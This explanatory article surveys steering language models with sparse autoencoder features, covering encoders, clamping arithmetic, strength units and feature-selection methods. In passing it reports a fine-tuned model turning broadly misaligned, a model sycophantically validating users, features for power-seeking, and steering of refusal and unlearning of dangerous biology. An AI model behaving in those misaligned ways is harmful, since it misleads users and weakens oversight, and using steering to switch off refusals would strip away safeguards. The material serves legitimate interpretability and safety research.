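# Steering safety-relevant behavior with sparse autoencoder features

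## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it differs from a contrastive direction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as a city, a bug in a program or a passage about betrayal. Steering with SAE features means raising or lowering the strength of a feature while the model generates text, in order to change the output. Researchers have tried this on safety-relevant behavior, including refusal of harmful requests, social and political bias, deception, and help with weapons. They want to know whether the model's behavior changes as the feature's description would suggest, and what else changes.

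### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the string and runs the model again. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks called layers. For each token, the model carries a vector, or list of numbers, through the layers. In Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini, each vector has 3,072 numbers. Every layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is called an activation.

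Information passes between tokens only from earlier to later. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of two sentences, one about a bar that closes at four and one about a bar made of metal. Both begin "The bar", so the model has the same activation at "bar" in both, because the words that would settle the meaning come later. An activation is thus a summary of the text so far. Editing it affects all the layers above and, through them, the tokens that follow.

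Most SAE work on steering uses the residual stream at a single layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model, because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The residual stream also has fewer dimensions than the layers' internal neurons, so training takes less compute. Because it sums the output of all earlier layers, it can capture a concept that several of those layers each compute in part. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) chose the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini simply because their training loss was far lower there than at the other layers they tried, and they did not investigate why.

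### Why directions and not neurons

Looking for a concept in a single neuron mostly fails in large language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that neurons matching one clean concept seem to be rare, and that many respond to several unrelated things. In the residual stream, there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to represent a concept, because one could apply any invertible linear map to the vectors, undo it in the weights that use them, and get a model that behaves identically with entirely different coordinates.

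Researchers look for directions in the space of activations because, under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction and the distance along it to the concept's strength. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to that of "queen".

A space of 3,072 dimensions has room for only 3,072 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably represents many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the model stores them along directions that are nearly at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, when a concept is present, it also produces a weak signal for every concept whose direction overlaps with its own, which is called interference.

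*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three concepts are represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero then recovers the correct strengths exactly. But if all three concepts are equally present, their vectors sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no concepts present. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few concepts are present at once. The overlap between directions also suggests a difficulty for steering, since pushing the first concept up by one unit lowers the projections onto the other two directions by half a unit each. Overlaps in a real model are likely to be much smaller, but there are far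 more of them.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and found that the networks use superposition once the inputs are sparse enough, but they said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. Two years later, Templeton and colleagues still regarded superposition as a useful theory that nobody had tested much. Some concepts are also not represented by one direction each, though an SAE trained on such activations will still return a dictionary of single directions. Shi and colleagues describe work in which days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, but they note that the interpretation of these circles is contested.

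### The autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to recover the set. The SAE does this in two steps. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes an activation value for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

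$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the thing the feature adds to the activation when it is active. Training adjusts all the weights so as to minimize, on average over a great many activations,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the total activity of the features, so training favors a reconstruction from a few features over an equally accurate one from many. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the activation values and lengthening the directions to match. Templeton and colleagues used this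 loss. It doesn't measure interpretability directly, and they say that they used accuracy and sparsity together as a proxy for it.

Each feature thus has two vectors, an encoder vector for detecting it and a decoder vector for rebuilding the activation. Steering uses the decoder vector. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this vector is the more natural representation of the feature, because detection weights need not cleanly represent what they detect.

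Three SAE designs are common in the steering literature. The first is the ReLU SAE described above, whose penalty also makes activation values systematically too small. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the JumpReLU design.

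SAEs vary widely in size. O'Brien and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on Phi-3 Mini with 24,576 features, eight for every dimension of the residual stream, of which 32 were active on any token. Training took about a week on one GPU. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. The three SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the reconstruction error, which is the part an SAE fails to reproduce, was up to 35% of the variance.

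### What a label describes

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and usually have another language model describe what the passages have in common. Claude wrote most of the short descriptions in Anthropic's published list of safety-relevant features, which includes "Expressions of desire to seize power" and "Villainous plots to take over the world". The website Neuronpedia hosts machine-written labels for public SAEs such as Gemma Scope.

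Features can also be labeled using human tags. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from the Stack Exchange forums, which users tag by topic, and treated every feature as a crude classifier that predicts a tag when the feature fires on a large enough share of a post's tokens. Each feature gets the tag it predicts best, provided the match passes further filters. One filter uses a score for how well the feature is likely to steer, so the labels don't depend only on when features fire.

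A feature's label is based mainly on its strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues had a model grade how well the proposed descriptions of a few features fit about a thousand activations each. The descriptions fit strong activations very well and weak ones less well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online commentary, makes a rough estimate by eye from the published graph that fewer than a tenth of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations are strong enough for the name to fit. Templeton and colleagues would reply that accuracy matters most for the strongest activations because they affect the model most. This is a reasonable point, but the name still describes the feature's extremes rather than its full range of activations.

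A more serious problem for steering is that a label describes when a feature fires, which may not predict what happens when someone forces it on. Templeton and colleagues concede that a feature could respond consistently to something yet have no function, and O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier evidence that descriptions that accurately capture when a feature fires can still fail to predict the effects of steering.

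*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) gives examples, from a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, of labels that named an effect steering did not reliably produce and labels that missed an effect it did produce. Three features had Neuronpedia labels relating to JSON, a data format. When Xie steered with each one on prompts from which the instruction to use JSON had been removed, the model used JSON in 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of cases. Two other features had labels with no visible connection to letter case, but steering with them made the model write entirely in lowercase 91% and 92% of the time, against 0% without steering. Xie recommends treating such labels as a supplementary reference. These cases suggest that is about right, since a label can help in choosing which features to try, but only testing shows what steering with them does.

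An SAE can apparently score well on interpretability without having found the directions that the model uses. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, who restricted SAEs so that their directions stayed close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Shi and colleagues also propose a scale of claims, in which showing that a concept can be read from an activation ranks near the bottom and a causal claim requires an intervention.

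### The contrastive direction

There is a simpler way to get a direction, and it needs no dictionary. Collect a set $P$ of activations from examples that show a behavior, and a set $N$ from matched examples that do not. The contrastive direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

Xie runs the same tasks with and without an instruction and averages the paired differences in activations, which gives the same vector as subtracting one mean activation from the other. For refusal, one might compare harmful requests with harmless ones.

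How this relates to SAE features follows from the decoder equation. Every activation is a bias, plus a sum of features, plus a reconstruction error $e$. Put that into the definition of $v$ and the bias cancels:

$$v = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,P} - \bar{f}_i^{\,N}\right) d_i + \left(\bar{e}^{\,P} - \bar{e}^{\,N}\right)$$

The bars are averages over each set. In terms of the dictionary, a contrastive direction is a mixture of every feature whose average activation differs between the two sets, even if the difference is unrelated to the behavior. If the harmful requests are also ruder and more often about chemistry, the mixture includes features for rudeness and chemistry. Matching the examples carefully reduces this problem. Shi and colleagues point out that a difference of averages can also miss a property that varies differently in the two sets but has the same average in both. Steering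 with one SAE feature keeps a single term of the sum, which removes the rudeness and chemistry but also removes any part of the behavior that is in other features or in the reconstruction error.

Finding a contrastive direction requires a new set of labelled examples for each behavior, but then only a subtraction. An SAE takes a lot of computation to train, but this is done only once. After that, Templeton and colleagues say, finding a relevant feature typically takes one or a few well-chosen prompts. The search can also reveal things nobody thought to look for, which a contrast designed in advance is unlikely to do. But an SAE may have no feature for something the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the 34-million-feature SAE seemed to have features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion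 live features to include a concept found once in a billion tokens, and that recovering every feature in every layer would take more computation than training the model did.

They also compared the two methods in seven cases where steering with a feature had worked, building a contrastive direction from the same one or two examples on each side. The contrastive direction steered about as well as the feature in two cases and did not steer usefully in the other five. This is weak evidence that features steer better, because the comparison included only cases where the feature had already succeeded, and they expected that the contrastive method might do as well or better with more examples.

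Predictable and narrow control would justify the expense of an SAE. If a feature stands for one thing, its label should indicate in advance what changing its activation will do, and since few features are active at a time, the rest of the model's behavior should stay roughly the same. A developer could then turn up refusal, or turn down deception, without retraining the model or guessing at side effects. Templeton and colleagues hoped that features might one day help to detect and stop very harmful behavior reliably, but said that their own work did not show any feature to be useful for safety. The hope fails if the model still answers harmful requests when a "refusal" feature is turned up, or if it refuses them but can no longer do arithmetic.

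## How a feature is clamped, added or removed while the model runs

The SAE is not part of the model, so researchers change a feature by adding code that intercepts the activation at one layer as the model runs, edits it and passes the edited version on. The model's weights stay the same, and turning the code off restores the original behavior. The best-known edit is clamping, which fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value, whatever the input.

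### Clamping step by step

Write $z_f$ for the current activation value of feature $f$ and $d_f$ for its decoder direction. To clamp the feature to a value $a$, Templeton and colleagues do the following at every token:

1. Run the encoder on the activation $x$ to get the values of all the features, including $z_f$.
2. Run the decoder to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and store the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
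3. Replace $z_f$ by $a$ and leave every other feature alone.
4. Run the decoder again on the edited values to get a new reconstruction $\hat{x}'$.
5. Add $e$ back and pass $x' = \hat{x}' + e$ to the next layer.

The decoder computes a weighted sum, so changing one value changes one term, and $\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + (a - z_f)\,d_f$. Adding $e$ to both sides, and using $\hat{x} + e = x$, gives

$$x' = x + (a - z_f)\,d_f$$

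The other features, the bias and the error cancel, so clamping amounts to adding a steering vector whose size depends on the input through $z_f$. For most SAEs, the code needs only the feature's encoder weights and decoder direction. TopK SAEs require loading the whole encoder, because a feature counts as active only if it is among the $k$ largest.

Suppose that $x = (2, 1, 0)$, that $d_f = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1, and that $z_f = 1$. Clamping the feature to 10 adds nine times the decoder direction:

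$$x' = (2, 1, 0) + 9 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (7.4, 8.2, 0)$$

The length of the activation rises from about 2.2 to about 11. The part of $x$ at right angles to $d_f$ stays at length 1 but falls from 45% of the total length to 9%. Transformers typically rescale an activation to a standard length before a layer uses it, so the rest of the information in the activation reaches later layers at about a fifth of its former strength.

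If $z_f$ is already 12 on another token, clamping it to 10 adds $-2\,d_f$, which weakens the feature when the aim was to strengthen it. Adding $9\,d_f$, which was the same edit as the clamp on the first token, still strengthens it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used addition to avoid such sign flips. They can happen only if $a$ is below a value that the feature reaches by itself, so clamping to several times the observed maximum largely avoids them. Minimum clamping also avoids them, because it raises the feature to $a$ if it is below $a$ and otherwise does nothing.

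### Other edits

Additive steering adds a fixed multiple $s$ of the feature's decoder direction $d_f$ and does not need the encoder. Neuronpedia stores a custom steering vector with only a model, a layer, a position within the layer and a default strength, and the vector can also come from contrasting examples. The table compares the main edits, using the activation from the example above and assuming that $d_f$ has length 1.

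| Edit | Vector added to $x$ | Result for $x = (2, 1, 0)$, $z_f = 1$ | If the feature is inactive ($z_f = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to $a$ | $(a - z_f)\,d_f$ | $a = 10$: (7.4, 8.2, 0) | Adds $a\,d_f$ |
| Add a fixed multiple | $s\,d_f$ | $s = 9$: (7.4, 8.2, 0) | Adds $s\,d_f$ |
| Multiply by $c$ | $(c - 1)\,z_f\,d_f$ | $c = 5$: (4.4, 4.2, 0) | Does nothing |
| Set to zero | $-z_f\,d_f$ | (1.4, 0.2, 0) | Does nothing |
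| Project out the direction | $-(x \cdot d_f)\,d_f$ | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | Removes any component along $d_f$ |
| Clamp to a negative value $-a$ | $-(a + z_f)\,d_f$ | $a = 10$: (−4.6, −7.8, 0) | Subtracts $a\,d_f$ |
| Conditional steering | Any of these, but only if a trigger fires | Depends on the trigger | Depends on the trigger |

The last column matters because nearly all features are inactive on any given token. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge, in a conversation where the feature had been inactive. When a feature is inactive, clamping it to $a$ and adding $a\,d_f$ are the same edit, which may be why researchers use the names loosely. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of social bias in the same model, describes its method as adding a constant, but cites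 Templeton and colleagues, who clamp, for the details.

*AxBench* (2025) compared adding SAE features with clamping them. Two Gemma 2 models had to work a given concept into their answers to ordinary instructions, and a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and presence of the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Across 500 concepts, adding features scored 0.165 on average, clamping them 0.088 and minimum clamping 0.090.

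This gap is puzzling, since all three edits are identical where the feature is inactive, and most of the instructions presumably had nothing to do with the concept. The feature may become active once the answer mentions the concept, but that should matter little if the target is several times the maximum. The clamping formula in *AxBench* may explain the gap, because it takes $z_f$ straight from the encoder weights, without the bias or the threshold that turns weak values into zeros. If the code did the same, $z_f$ was rarely zero, and clamping disturbed the activation by a varying amount even where the feature was inactive. This would also fit the odd result that very small clamping targets affected the output much as very large ones did. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that clamping is worse in general. Jørgensen and Hansen later got much better scores on the same benchmark by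 clamping, though they also chose their features differently.

Multiplying a feature's activation can strengthen or weaken something already in the text, but can't introduce it. Anthropic suggested multiplicative steering as future work, along with projection and conditional steering, out of concern that additive steering may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model.

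Setting a feature to zero may not remove all of the activation's component along $d_f$. In the example it leaves $(1.4, 0.2, 0)$, which still has a component of length 1 along $d_f$. The original component was 2, but the SAE attributed only half of it to this feature and the rest to other features or to the error. Projecting out the direction removes the whole component, but it also weakens every other feature whose direction overlaps with $d_f$. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses both zeroing and mean-ablation, a milder intervention that sets the feature to its average value over a task and so slightly raises it where it was inactive.

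A feature can also be clamped to a negative value. The encoder never produces negative values, but the decoder can use them, and they push in the opposite direction. Templeton and colleagues tried this with a feature that fires on errors in code. When they clamped the feature to a large positive value, Claude 3 Sonnet predicted an error message for code that had no bug. When they clamped it to a large negative value on buggy code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found that setting features to zero did not remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and they had to use negative values instead. One plausible reason zeroing failed is the leftover component in the example above.

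Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* that Farrell and colleagues made the feature negative only on tokens where it was already active. In this simple form of conditional steering, the feature is its own trigger. The trigger can also be a different feature, as in one of Khoriaty and colleagues' methods, or a separate classifier run on the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues propose. The activation is unchanged where the trigger doesn't fire, so side effects are limited to inputs that set it off, including false alarms. However, steering also does nothing for inputs that the trigger misses.

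### What happens without the reconstruction error

If the code leaves out the final addition of $e$, the next layer receives

$$\hat{x}' = x + (a - z_f)\,d_f - e$$

If the SAE's reconstruction error is not added back, the model loses everything the SAE failed to capture on every edited token, even when the clamp value $a$ equals the feature's current value $z_f$. If the steered model then did worse on a test, either the feature or the missing error could be responsible, and telling them apart would require also testing the model on unedited reconstructions. With the error added back, clamping a feature to its current value reproduces the original model exactly, so any change in the output comes from the edit.

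The effect of leaving out the reconstruction error depends on the SAE. O'Brien and colleagues treat the error as optional in their formal description, but they added it back in their experiments on Phi-3 Mini. They also ran the model on reconstructions alone and found its benchmark scores largely unaffected.

If the SAE captured only part of a concept, keeping the error $e$ prevents full removal, because the rest of the concept is in $e$, which the code passes on unchanged.

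### Layers, tokens and numbers of features

An SAE belongs to one layer, so choosing a feature also determines which layer to edit. In *AxBench*, adding features worked a little better at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model. The scores were 0.177 at layer 10 and 0.151 at layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model, and 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31 of the 9-billion-parameter one. As the edit got stronger, the concept became more prominent and then less so in the earlier layers, while in the later layers its prominence mostly kept rising.

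Papers differ more in which tokens they edit. Templeton and colleagues steered at every token, as did Anthropic, who later noted that this changes how the model processes the user's question as well as how it answers, and suggested that steering only the response might give cleaner results. Jørgensen and Hansen steered at every token, including the special one that marks the beginning of the text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) edits every position except the first, where many transformers have an abnormally large activation that later tokens draw on heavily.

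Some studies apply the edit at a single token. Duan added the feature's direction only at the last token of each 48-token passage and measured the change in the model's prediction of the next token. This isolates the feature's immediate effect but gives little evidence of its effect on a long answer, where the edit acts again at every new token.

To edit several features at once, the code adds the edits together and passes on $x + \sum_j (a_j - z_j)\,d_j$. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a single feature beyond its previously observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature normally fires together with several related ones, so raising it alone has less effect. If so, moderate changes to a group of features might achieve as much as an extreme change to one, though clamping them all to the same value may not be the best method. *Steering grids for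 sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) proposes testing a feature alone, then jointly with a set of features, and then replacing it with a random direction matched to the edit. The joint test can reveal an effect that single-feature steering misses because neighboring features compensate. The random direction helps separate the feature's effect from the effect of disturbing the model by the same amount.

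### Why strengths in different papers are not comparable

Papers report steering strength in at least four different units.

| Source | Model | Strength | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Typically −10 to 10 | Multiples of the feature's observed maximum |
| *AxBench* | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 0.4 to 100 (clamping) | Multiples of the feature's observed maximum |
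| O'Brien and colleagues | Phi-3 Mini | 10 and 12 | Absolute activation |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | Absolute activation |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma 2 9B | 100 to 575 | Absolute activation |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | −300 and −500 | Absolute activation |
| *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* | Several | 0.25 | Standard deviations of the feature's score |
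| *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* | Several | Varies by model | Scaled to the length of the activations |

Anthropic's bias study used a "steering factor" and found that values from −5 to 5 did little damage. The study refers to Templeton and colleagues for its method, so the factor is presumably also a multiple of the feature's observed maximum activation. If so, a factor of 5 could be a smaller or larger edit than O'Brien and colleagues' absolute value of 12, depending on the feature. Five times the maximum is 10 for a feature with a maximum of 2, but 250 for one with a maximum of 50.

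Absolute values do not carry over between models either, because one model's activations can be many times longer than another's. These values also depend on how the SAE's developers scaled its inputs and decoder directions. Multiples of the maximum correct for some of this, but the maximum depends on which texts the researchers searched, and a single unusual passage can raise it. In practice this may not matter much. When *AxBench* took the maximum from its own evaluation data instead of from Neuronpedia, the average score for addition changed only from 0.165 to 0.152.

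The length of the edit divided by the length of the activation would be easier to compare across experiments. In the worked example, this ratio is $9 / 2.2$, or about 4. But it doesn't account for how many tokens and features an experiment edits, or how sensitive the later layers are to a particular direction. Templeton and colleagues found that the strength needed to change behavior varied between features within one model, and the best factor in *AxBench* varied between concepts. Researchers therefore usually try a range of strengths for each feature and choose one based on the results.

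## How the features to steer are chosen

An SAE has thousands or millions of features, and many that respond to a concept are no use for producing it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two features from Gemma 2. One, at layer 8, fires on the word "primary", but steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, at layer 22, doesn't fire on hair-related words, but steering with it made the model continue "She saw a" with a girl whose hair was a mess.

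A feature affects the output only through what later layers do with it. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes pairs of features that fire on the same prompt but connect to entirely different later features, so only one of the two affects the answer. Showing a language model each candidate's main downstream features modestly improved its guesses about which candidate would steer the output.

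Methods of choosing features range from reading their labels to steering with each candidate and grading the results. Methods that test a feature's causal effect more directly usually take more work per feature, so many studies shortlist features with a less demanding method and then apply a more direct one.

### Labels and interpretability scores

The simplest method is to search the labels for the behavior. Labels can mislead, as they did for Xie's JSON features, so one might trust only those that fit well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested a version of this idea by comparing whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new passages would activate it. To score steering,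 they ran the *AxBench* test on 100 random features from each SAE.

The SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall coefficient of 0.298. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse.

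Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the output and compared each SAE's interpretability with its percentage gain in steering score from selection. The coefficient was −0.069, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. The result doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the percentage gain also depends on the starting score, and an SAE that steered well before selection had less room to improve. The comparison is also between whole SAEs, so it doesn't settle whether the better-labelled of two features in the same SAE is the better choice.

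Label quality may also be part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to human tags and found that dropping their filter for causal effect made only a modest difference to steering.

### Active features and activation differences

Researchers can also start from the behavior and see which features activate when the model shows it. A single response can be enough, as in O'Brien and colleagues' search for refusal features in Phi-3 Mini. However, a response also activates features for its topic, grammar and tone, and someone has to separate these from the features related to the behavior.

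A program can do part of the selection by comparing two sets of texts. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares each feature's average activation on texts that show the behavior with its average on neutral texts, then builds a steering direction from the features with the largest differences. This amounts to keeping only the largest terms of a contrastive direction written as a sum of features, so it still depends on well-matched texts.

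Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four rankings of this kind on Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 2 7B. The rankings used the difference in mean activation, the difference in how often a feature fires, a combination of those two, and the mutual information between a feature's activation and the behavior. Steering success generally rose quickly and then leveled off or fell as the number of selected features grew from 100 to 1,500. The researchers also built 32 sets of 100 features, each combining the top 50 with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100. This shows that the top 100 is not the best possible set, but the finding is weak because 32 random draws will probably include some that do better by chance.

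Liu and colleagues attribute missed features to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features, some of which get low scores. They add features whose directions are close to those of high-ranking ones. With the mean-difference ranking, this raised the success rate at making text less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 73.77% to 73.79% in Gemma 2 2B. Most gains with the other rankings and tasks were below two percentage points.

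In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) builds a set of features one at a time. Each step adds the feature that, combined with those already in the set, should bring the model's activation pattern closest to that of the target texts. The algorithm skips features that would move the pattern too far from that of general text. On a task with seven kinds of discussion question, the method outperformed an earlier contrastive SAE method on six of them in Llama 3.1 8B.

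All these methods use activations to predict the effect of an edit. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that this can't work in general. If the activations in a dataset never vary along some direction, a term that depends only on movement along that direction can be added to the function from activations to outputs without changing any output on the dataset. The added term does change the effect of an edit along that direction, so the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In the paper's experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay along directions in which the observed activations didn't vary, partly because each group had at most eleven prompts.

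Activation rankings can fail, although the theorem allows that they often work in practice. In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed that probability, but zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403.

### Input features, output features and the output score

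Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model is processing, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens it generates. To tell the two apart, they first use the logit lens to find the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. This technique multiplies the direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores.

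The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the largest feature activation on that prompt. They then take whichever token on the list ranks highest in the model's prediction of the next token. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

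$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{unsteered}}$$

A score near 1 means that steering makes one of the listed tokens almost certain to come next. The calculation takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both, and those tended to steer oddly. One feature that promoted "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", a word that often follows it.

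About 60% of features had output scores below 0.01. Discarding them raised the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text by about 0.4, from a baseline between 0.5 and 0.6. This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. *AxBench* is a more independent test because a language model judges whether the concept is present. Requiring an output score of at least 0.1 raised the *AxBench* score of Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

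Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement, measured against the 0.191 and 0.140 that *AxBench* originally reported. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gains were 86% and 21%. The filter also removes concepts with weak features from the average, so the filtered score covers an easier set of concepts. A developer who needs to control a particular behavior can't drop it because its feature is weak.

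The output score seems best suited to behaviors with a characteristic vocabulary. Refusals often contain words such as "sorry" and "cannot", but deception has no obvious equivalent. A low score is also weak evidence that steering with a feature won't work. Features in the middle layers mostly get low scores, yet Templeton and colleagues changed Claude 3 Sonnet's behavior dramatically by steering in the middle of the model.

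Wang and colleagues select features without a list of words. They amplify each feature, measure the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens, and favor features that cause a large change in either direction. The table gives the average *AxBench* scores.

| Selection method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
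| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in their table imply about 30%. They steered with several groups of features and kept the best group for each SAE, so some of the gain probably comes from this trial steering. The measure also ignores the content of the change, so a feature that made the model repeat one irrelevant word could score well.

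### Attribution

Attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular response. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used attribution to look for the causes of two kinds of bad behavior.

Let $L$ be the negative log-probability that the model assigns to a response, and let $x_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt. To test feature $i$ directly, one could replace the component of $x_t$ along $d_i$ with its average value over many prompts, run the model again and see how much $L$ rises. A large rise would mean that the feature had made the response more likely. But the SAE had about 2 million features, and each would need its own run. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore use a first-order approximation:

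$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

$\bar{x}$ is the average activation, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $x_t$, which gives how fast $L$ changes as the activation moves slightly in any direction. The formula multiplies that rate by the distance back to the average. Suppose the component along $d_i$ is 3 above its average and each extra unit lowers $L$ by 0.2. Then $\delta_{i,t} = -(-0.2) \times 3 = 0.6$, so returning the component to its average would make the response about 45% less likely. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for all features at once.

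To focus on the behavior, they took two responses to the same prompt, one showing the behavior and one not. They averaged each feature's attribution over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the result for the good response from the result for the bad one, and averaged these differences over many such pairs. Activations on the prompt are identical for both responses because they can't depend on text that comes later, so the difference in attribution comes entirely from the gradients.

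In one experiment, the model had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and the researchers collected 35 pairs of responses. In the other, the model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs. In both experiments, they selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. For comparison, they selected the 100 whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate well-behaved one. They steered with each selected feature, pushing it down in the misbehaving model and up in the well-behaved one, and graded the new responses.

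In both experiments, more of the features chosen by attribution than by activation could steer toward or away from the behavior, and their average effect was larger. Many of the features that attribution chose for misalignment promoted related words, such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but the gradients may not explain all of the improvement, because the attribution ranking also used matched good and bad responses from one model, while the activation ranking compared two models.

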